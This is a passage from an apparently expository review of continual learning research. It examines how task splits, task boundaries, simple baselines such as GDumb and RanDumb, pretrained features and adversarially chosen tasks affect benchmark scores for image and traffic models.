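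The size of the first task may matter as much as its share of the classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet divided into ten equal tasks, FeCAM reached 36.2% and R-DFCIL 29.4%, the reverse of their order on ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks. Magistri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of generating synthetic images for so many classes at a higher resolution. But the first task also had 100 classes, enough to learn fairly general features. Rebuffi and colleagues had found a similar reversal. Freezing the features after the first batch did worse than learning without forgetting on CIFAR-100 but better on ImageNet in batches of 100 classes. EFC++ still did better than freezing on the ten ImageNet tasks, reaching 44.7%.

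*Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, concludes that methods generally do better when the first task has 50 classes, probably because they learn more varied features from it. The results for EWC and learning without forgetting, which both lost 10 points or more, seem to contradict this, probably because nearly all the methods in the survey's comparison stored old images. Without stored images, these two methods remember mainly the most recent classes, and the last task has 5 classes after the large start but 10 in the equal division.

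Rypeść and colleagues also found that a large first task narrows the differences between methods. Their method, SEED, trains five partly separate networks and updates only one of them for each new task. On CIFAR-100, it beat the next-best method by 15 to 18 points with tasks of equal size, but by only 1 to 5 points with a large first task. On 100 classes from ImageNet, FeTrIL, which uses frozen features, did better than SEED when 10 or 20 small tasks followed a large one. The researchers took the baseline results for the large first task from another paper, so differences in training may account for some of the change between the two settings.

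### A path cut into 5, 10 or 50 tasks

Korte and colleagues also varied the number of tasks in their experiment with a student network and a gradually moving teacher. They represented the teacher's path with 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total at 10,000 training examples, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200 examples. The number of training steps was also the same in all three versions.

When the path was divided more finely, the student's error after the last task was higher at positions where the teacher had been most unlike its final state. It was lower where the teacher had resembled that state, even at positions the student had passed much earlier. An average over the path would hide part of this change, because error rose at some positions and fell at others. The pattern also depended on the order of the tasks, as the reversed and shuffled runs had shown.

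Changing the number of tasks also changed how many versions of the teacher the student learned from, because the teacher is fixed during each task. A student with five tasks learns from only five versions, whereas one with fifty tasks learns from fifty. A stricter test would generate one sequence of examples from a steadily changing teacher, then divide it into tasks.

Korte and colleagues distinguish three levels of describing such an experiment: the data stream, its division into tasks, and the learner. A word such as "similarity" means something different at each level. In CIFAR-100, a photograph of an apple resembles one of a pear however researchers group the classes. How much two tasks resemble each other depends on the division, including which classes share a task. Whether that resemblance causes forgetting depends on the learner, as Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments with animals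 and objects showed. Researchers who claim that similar tasks cause more forgetting should therefore specify which kind of similarity they mean.

### How boundaries change the score

The levels help to separate how moving a task boundary affects the network from how it affects the scores. Forgetting and backward transfer are averages over tasks, so they depend on where the tasks begin and end. Korte and colleagues point out that if nothing in training depends on the boundaries, moving them can't change the network or its accuracy on any image, but it can still change the forgetting score.

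In an invented example, a network learns the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 one after another, and its training does not depend on how researchers later group the digits. The researchers test it after each digit and get these accuracies, in percent.

| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning 0 | 90 | – | – | – |
| After learning 1 | 60 | 90 | – | – |
| After learning 2 | 50 | 70 | 90 | – |
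| After learning 3 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 |

If each digit is a task, the first three tasks lose 50, 40 and 30 points, so forgetting is 40 points. If the researchers instead count 0 and 1 as the first task and 2 and 3 as the second, accuracy on the first task is (60 + 90) / 2 = 75% when it ends and (40 + 50) / 2 = 45% after the second, so forgetting is 30 points. The network and its answers are the same, but the formula no longer counts the loss on 0 while the network learned 1, because that loss now happens within the first task. It also no longer counts the loss on 2, because 2 is now part of the last task, which the formula leaves out. If the first task is 0 alone and the second contains the other three digits, forgetting is 50 points.

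Final accuracy is 60% under both equal divisions. Under the uneven one, it is still 60% if each digit counts equally, but (40 + 66.7) / 2 = 53.3% if each task counts equally. When a 50-class first task is followed by ten small ones, the first task makes up half of the final score under Magistri and colleagues' formula, but would make up only one eleventh under an equal average over tasks.

### How boundaries change training

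Task boundaries also change the network itself when a method does something at each one, as EWC and learning without forgetting do. When a task ends, a replay method may also choose which images to store. With fifty tasks instead of ten, these steps happen five times as often, each time with less data.

Task boundaries usually affect even a plain network. In most experiments with several passes, researchers shuffle the images within a task and train on them repeatedly before moving to the next task, so the way classes are divided into tasks determines which ones the network sees together. Going from 2 to 50 classes per task on CIFAR-100 therefore changes the order of the training images as well as the metrics.

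A forgetting score alone can mislead when the number of tasks changes. Magistri and colleagues replaced EFC++'s penalty with feature distillation, which penalizes all changes to the features equally. With this penalty, going from ten to twenty equal CIFAR-100 tasks reduced forgetting from 12.7 to 8.8 points. But final accuracy also fell, from 40.4% to 29.0%, because the network learned each new task much less well, with learning accuracy dropping from 51.8% to 35.9%.

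### Moving the boundaries in network traffic

In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), Filat, Hussain and colleagues kept the data, model and training budget fixed and changed only the task boundaries. They used 40 weeks of network traffic records from a Czech internet provider rather than images. These records form a natural stream with no built-in tasks. They trained a small Transformer to predict one traffic measurement ten minutes ahead for each of 100 internet addresses, using data from the previous two days.

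The stream was split into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gave about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The table shows the average squared error (multiplied by 1,000) and forgetting, which here means the rise in error on old tasks. Lower is better for both.

| | Error: 9 days | Error: 30 days | Error: 44 days | Forgetting: 9 days | Forgetting: 30 days | Forgetting: 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
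| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |

With 9-day tasks, EWC has the highest error of the four, and the plain network hardly forgets. With 44-day tasks, EWC has the lowest error, and the plain network forgets a great deal. Whether protection against forgetting seems necessary therefore depends on how long the tasks are, even with the same traffic data. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliable the smaller differences are.

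Errors are harder to compare between task lengths than within a single task length. Filat and colleagues divided the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, so the task boundaries affect the scale of the errors. An error of 5 units becomes a scaled squared error of 0.0025 when the maximum is 100, but only 0.0006 when it is 200. Longer tasks tend to have higher maximums, which should make their errors look smaller, so scaling alone probably doesn't explain the high errors at 44 days. With only six tasks, one unusually hard stretch could also raise the average for every method.

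The experiment also does not separate the effect of task boundaries on metrics from their effect on training. The plain network's error nearly triples between 30 and 44 days, even though it takes no step to protect old tasks. But Filat and colleagues trained on each task for several passes and stopped when its validation error no longer improved, so the boundaries determined which data the network revisited and when training stopped, as well as which data they used for testing. To isolate the effect on metrics, they could have trained one network in a single pass, with no action at any boundary, and scored it under all three divisions.

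Filat and colleagues also propose a way to detect a fragile division before training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between the tasks' data change. By this measure, the 9-day division is the most fragile, with a score of 0.12, compared with 0.08 for 30 days and 0.06 for 44. By a related measure, which compares whole divisions, the 30-day and 44-day ones are the most alike. Filat and colleagues argue that such structural differences carry over into the results, but the errors are close for 9 and 30 days and far apart for 30 and 44, which should have been the most similar pair. The measures may still show how sensitive a division is to small shifts, but these three divisions give little reason to use them to predict changes in error.

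### What benchmarks leave unstated

Korte and colleagues also checked what 14 benchmarks specify about their tasks, from Split MNIST to tests for robots and language models. Nearly all specify whether the model receives the task's identity, but only seven specify how researchers constructed the tasks. Few specify how broad each task is or how similar the tasks are. Split CIFAR-100 gives the number of classes per task, but ten kinds of flower are less varied than ten unrelated objects. Its standard split groups classes at random without specifying how similar the classes in a task are, and researchers often draw a new grouping for each run.

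Only LIBERO, a benchmark for robots, states which factors vary within each of its groups of tasks. Only Continual World, another robot benchmark, measures how its tasks are related, by testing how much learning one helps with another, and the result depends on the learner used as a reference. None of the 14 benchmarks varies how suddenly the data change while keeping fixed how often old data return, so a difference in results could come from either. The amount of learning in a "task" also varies widely. In one benchmark a task is telling two handwritten digits apart, and in another it is an entire dataset of instructions for a language model.

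## Do simple baselines and pretrained models already solve these benchmarks?

Simple baselines nearly solve the MNIST benchmarks. A classifier built on fixed random features matches a network that trains once on all the digits together, and a network trained on only 50 stored images per digit beats many methods designed for continual learning. Pretrained models score around 90% on the usual splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly because of what they learned in pretraining. Results on harder images could still improve a lot.

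If a method that hardly learns continually gets a high score, a high score is not evidence of continual learning. Other methods with the same score may still be learning continually, but a method has to beat the simple one before the benchmark can show that.

### Training only on the stored images

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) proposed a baseline that only collects images during the task series. It stores a fixed number of images and keeps the classes balanced. When a new class arrives and the memory is full, it deletes random images from the class with the most. At test time, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone. If the tester reveals the task, the network ignores all classes outside that task.

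The table compares GDumb's final accuracy with the best competing method in each test.

| | Stored images | GDumb | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, single pass | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Split CIFAR-10, single pass | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| Split MNIST, many passes | 4,400 | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Split SVHN, many passes | 4,400 | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Split CIFAR-100, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1% | 46.9% |
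| Split CIFAR-100, task known, single pass | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |

In the first test, plain replay had the same amount of memory and also trained on the rest of the data, but reached only 82.1%. Fifty images per digit are enough to learn MNIST fairly well, so a replay method can score in the eighties without learning anything from the images it didn't keep. With 4,400 stored images, GDumb also beat the 95.6% that Hsu and colleagues' simple replay reached.

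Some of GDumb's lead on photographs may come from better training. It makes many passes over its memory and uses CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. GDumb did not use CutMix on MNIST, so CutMix can't explain the result there.

CIFAR-100 is different because 20 photographs per class are too few to learn the classes well. iCaRL ended at 42.9% accuracy with the same memory, 19 points above GDumb, which is good evidence that it retained something from images it no longer stored. GDumb is therefore most useful as a minimum that any replay method should exceed.

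GDumb also did well in a CIFAR-100 test that began with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time. Its accuracy averaged 58.4%, compared with 44.2% for iCaRL. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania suggest that methods such as iCaRL deteriorate over many small tasks. But GDumb again had only 20 images per class, and a network trained from scratch on so few should do much worse than 58%. The test starts with a network already trained on the first 50 classes. If GDumb started from that network too, as it probably did, much of its accuracy came from the large first task.

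### Classifying with random features

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *RanDumb*, went further and removed the learning of features altogether. Their baseline turns the pixels $x$ of an image into a long list of features:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\sin(\omega_1^\top x),\dots,\cos(\omega_D^\top x),\sin(\omega_D^\top x)\right]$$

The vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ are drawn at random before training and stay fixed. The dot product of two images' feature vectors is approximately $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly this value falls as the distance between the images grows.

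For each class $c$, the method keeps the average feature vector $\mu_c$. It also keeps one matrix $S$ that records how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the smallest distance

$$\left(\phi(x)-\mu_c\right)^\top S^{-1}\left(\phi(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

where $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in directions where the features vary a lot anyway. Only the averages and $S$ change during training. They come out the same in whatever order the images arrive, so the method can't forget.

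The next table shows final accuracy when every task has one class and the network trains on each image once. PEC was the best earlier method that stores no images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Nearest class average, raw pixels | 82.0% | 27.7% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Replay, 500 stored images | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
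| PEC | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Joint baseline, one pass | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

On MNIST, comparing an image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, only about two points less than replay. RanDumb does at least as well as the joint baseline. It also beats PEC on two of the three photograph datasets.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that current methods learn worse features than random ones, and that the benchmarks may be too restrictive for good features to emerge. The low joint baselines support the second point. A network trained on all of CIFAR-100 together reached only 33% with one pass, while van de Ven and colleagues' joint baseline reached 49.8% with longer training. The conclusion is weaker for methods with more time or memory. With 1,000 stored CIFAR-10 images, GDumb scored 61.2%, ahead of RanDumb.

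RanDumb stores no images, but with 25,000 features, $S$ has 625 million entries, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. The whole MNIST training set takes up 47 megabytes, so keeping every image would use less memory. With 1,000 features, $S$ needs only about 4 megabytes, and MNIST accuracy falls by just 3.6 points, which still leaves RanDumb ahead of PEC.

### Frozen pretrained features

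The same idea works much better on photographs if a pretrained network supplies the features. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) freezes such a network, averages its features for each class, and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average. This method reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Li and colleagues reran two methods that train prompts (small extra inputs to a frozen network) and got 82.9% with L2P and 83.2% with DualPrompt. The pretrained networks may have differed, but these scores provide little evidence that the prompts improve accuracy.

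*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) made a similar comparison with a smaller pretrained network, testing nearest-average classification against DSDM, a continual learning method that uses the same features. Nearest-average classification did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CORe50, but DSDM did better on CIFAR-100.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues also tested prompt methods with one new class per task, after a first task of two classes. On CIFAR-100, L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt ended with between 2% and 3% accuracy, where guessing would score 1%. With the same pretrained network, RanDumb's classifier reached 84.5%. In Li and colleagues' runs with ten classes per task, all three prompt methods scored above 82%.

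Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues suggest that prompts trained on many classes bring out features that also help with later classes, while prompts trained on one or two don't. Batches with only one label may also have contributed to the collapse, as in Pfülb and Gepperth's 9+1 splits. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues kept each method's original settings and changed only the task sizes, so better tuning might prevent some of it. Korte and colleagues cite the result as an example of how much methods that use task boundaries depend on what each task contains.

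The next table, from the same experiments, compares RanDumb's classifier on frozen features with joint training to show how much accuracy could still improve. Both use a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers often get wrong.

| | Frozen features | Joint baseline | Difference in points |
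|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.5% | 91.1% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 93.8% | 7.0 |
| Car models | 69.1% | 86.9% | 17.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% | 86.6% | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.2% | 70.8% | 28.6 |

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues say the results leave limited scope for learning better features. That is fair for the bird images and CIFAR-100, but hard to accept for the last three rows, where a method that could adapt its features without forgetting might gain 20 points or more.

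### One pass with a pretrained model

Li and colleagues tested pretrained and untrained networks in a strict single-pass setting, with batches of ten images. The table shows final accuracy. RanPAC, DualPrompt and SD-LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, use a Vision Transformer. RAPF and MoE-Adapter4CL use CLIP in the reruns of their original experiments, and presumably use it here too.

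| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, from scratch | 10.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| ER-ACE, from scratch | 48.4% | 24.7% | 20.6% | 7.4% |
| DualPrompt | 82.3% | 76.2% | 81.2% | 62.8% |
| SD-LoRA | 89.2% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 75.3% |
| RanPAC | 94.4% | 88.1% | 84.1% | 69.7% |
| RAPF | 94.4% | 71.5% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 89.2% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 86.6% |

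The gap between EWC and RanPAC is very little evidence about how well each method prevents forgetting, because only RanPAC had a pretrained network. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists a fairer comparison for CIFAR-100, although the figures come from different papers. Plain replay with a pretrained transformer reached 67.9%, and RanPAC reached 92.2%. Pretraining therefore doesn't make every method equally good.

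Li and colleagues argue that CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet no longer separate pretrained methods well and recommend ImageNet-R. Scores do spread more widely there. The eight pretrained methods span 24 points on ImageNet-R and 17 on CIFAR-100. But without the two CLIP methods, the ranges are 13 and 12 points. Most of the extra spread therefore seems to come from CLIP, which may have seen far more drawings and paintings. (I leave out OCM, which the results list as pretrained although its original setup is not.)

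### What a high score can hide

A pretrained network may have already learned the classes that a benchmark treats as new. ImageNet-21K covers most everyday objects, so a network pretrained on it probably has features for apples and bicycles before its first CIFAR-100 task and only has to learn which labels go with them. The overlap is even clearer for Tiny ImageNet, which consists of downscaled ImageNet images.

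Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and was harder for ER-ACE and iCaRL, which trained from scratch. Yet four of the six methods that use a Vision Transformer scored higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. If their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, as is usual, the pretraining data probably included many of the same photographs in full size.

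Overlap with the pretraining data is hard to measure when developers don't publish those data. Korte and colleagues note that the unpublished data still affect the model's starting state. Chen and colleagues add that task difficulty is a poor substitute for a direct check, since a task can be easy for a model that hasn't seen it before.

As with RanDumb, a classifier that compares frozen features with class averages scores the same in sequence as in joint training, so its low forgetting follows from its design. Its accuracy depends on whether the features suit the new data, and they may not. RanPAC, for example, lost 29 points when Li and colleagues mixed classes from five datasets within each task. For methods that do adapt, an average can hide instability. Lai and colleagues found that the accuracy of HiDe-Prompt, another prompt method, varied by up to 20% between sequences of the same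 six CIFAR-100 classes.

A paper that uses a pretrained model should also report results for the same model with frozen features and a simple classifier. The gain over that baseline is better evidence for the paper's method than the method's total score.

### Shuffled pixels and pretrained models

Permuted MNIST makes much less sense for a model pretrained on natural images. A fully connected network learns to undo a shuffle by rearranging its first-layer weights during training, which a frozen network can't do. Fine-tuning doesn't remove this limitation for a Vision Transformer because, like a convolutional network, it applies the same weights to every patch.

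When MNIST digits are enlarged for a pretrained network, shuffling the pixels before enlarging is a different test from shuffling them afterward. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) includes a baseline that enlarges the digits from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels for a frozen ImageNet network, so each original pixel covers a block of about 8 by 8. A 16 by 16 patch in a Vision Transformer would then contain roughly four original pixels. Shuffling before enlarging would draw those four from unrelated parts of the digit, while shuffling afterward would produce much finer noise.

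Random features do not have this problem with a single shuffle, because shuffling leaves the distances between images unchanged and RanDumb's features depend almost entirely on those distances. RanDumb should therefore score about 98% on any one shuffle of MNIST. With several shuffles and shared labels, each class average would mix digits shuffled in different ways, which could lower accuracy without any forgetting.

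Shuffled images could still serve as a control. They resemble almost nothing in the pretraining data, so if a method loses its lead on them, that lead probably depended on pretrained features. But a low score would show only that the features don't fit the images, which is a different problem from forgetting. A more useful test is unfamiliar real images, such as chest X-rays, to which the same 2026 paper also applies its frozen baseline.

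### Choosing tasks that the model finds hard

Chen and colleagues' CLDyB responds to high scores by choosing each task to be difficult for the current models. It builds ten tasks of 20 classes each from 26 datasets with 2,403 classes.

To build a candidate task, it picks one class at random and then keeps adding the class whose average features are most similar to those already chosen. It groups the candidates by which models struggle with them, so that the selection doesn't contain only one kind of difficulty. A tree search then trains the models on different candidates, looks one task ahead, and favors those with the highest value of

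$$R=\text{Forgetting}-\text{Learning accuracy}$$

Final accuracy is roughly learning accuracy minus forgetting, so this amounts to looking for the lowest final accuracy.

Chen and colleagues ran the search with five methods together and then tested four other methods on the resulting tasks. They also built a held-out test from other datasets, with tasks in random order.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CLDyB | Held-out test |
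|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 67.9% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 79.9% |
| DualPrompt | 86.5% | 68.1% | 41.9% | 70.8% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 92.6% | 75.1% | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| RanPAC | 92.2% | 78.1% | 56.9% | 81.0% |

RanPAC scores 35 points lower on CLDyB than on CIFAR-100, but CLDyB also has twice as many classes and more varied images. Comparing CLDyB's chosen tasks with random tasks from the same 26 datasets reduces the effect of such differences. Across the nine methods, final accuracy was 26% lower on the chosen tasks, while retention (the negative of forgetting) was 9% lower. If both figures are percentage points, learning accuracy must have fallen by about 18 points. Most of the added difficulty would then come from learning to tell similar classes apart, and less from forgetting.

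CLDyB also predicted the held-out ranking of seven methods better than the older benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. Part of this difference comes from plain replay, which ranked last on the older benchmarks but fourth on both CLDyB and the held-out test. Chen and colleagues also copied the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R scores from other papers but ran CLDyB and the held-out test themselves, which probably made those two rankings agree more closely.

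Searching separately for each method produced different hard sequences. Two replay methods had more trouble with similar tasks, while LAE, which averages weights over time, and AFEC, which penalizes weight changes, had more trouble with dissimilar ones. This may help explain why studies disagree about whether similar neighboring tasks make a sequence easier. However, the search takes a lot of compute because it has to train the models repeatedly to choose the next task.

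### Limits on memory and computation

Giving every method the same resources also makes the comparison harder. Li and colleagues counted all the memory each method needs beyond the network itself, including stored images, features, old weights and prompts. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6% accuracy with 16 megabytes. On Tiny ImageNet, raising its memory from 16 to 439 megabytes improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. The accuracy of iCaRL, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, rose from about 35% with 4 megabytes to 91.4% with 100.

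That last result is less impressive than it looks, because a 100-megabyte memory could hold up to two thirds of the CIFAR-10 training set, which takes up about 154 megabytes. Leaving the network out of the memory count also favors pretrained models. A standard Vision Transformer of the kind RanPAC uses has about 86 million weights, which take up some 340 megabytes, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-100 training set.

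Limits on computation can also change how methods compare. A single-pass rule limits how often a method sees new images, but not how much computation it does on each one. In Prabhu, Torr and Dokania's timing comparison, GEM took 5,238 seconds, EWC 250, plain training 105 and GDumb 60, although GDumb ran on a slower graphics card. But GDumb's time covers only one round of training, and it has to train again whenever its memory has changed and someone needs an answer. Twenty rounds could take up to 20 minutes, far longer than EWC took. A fair limit on computation would therefore have to specify how often the system must be ready to answer.
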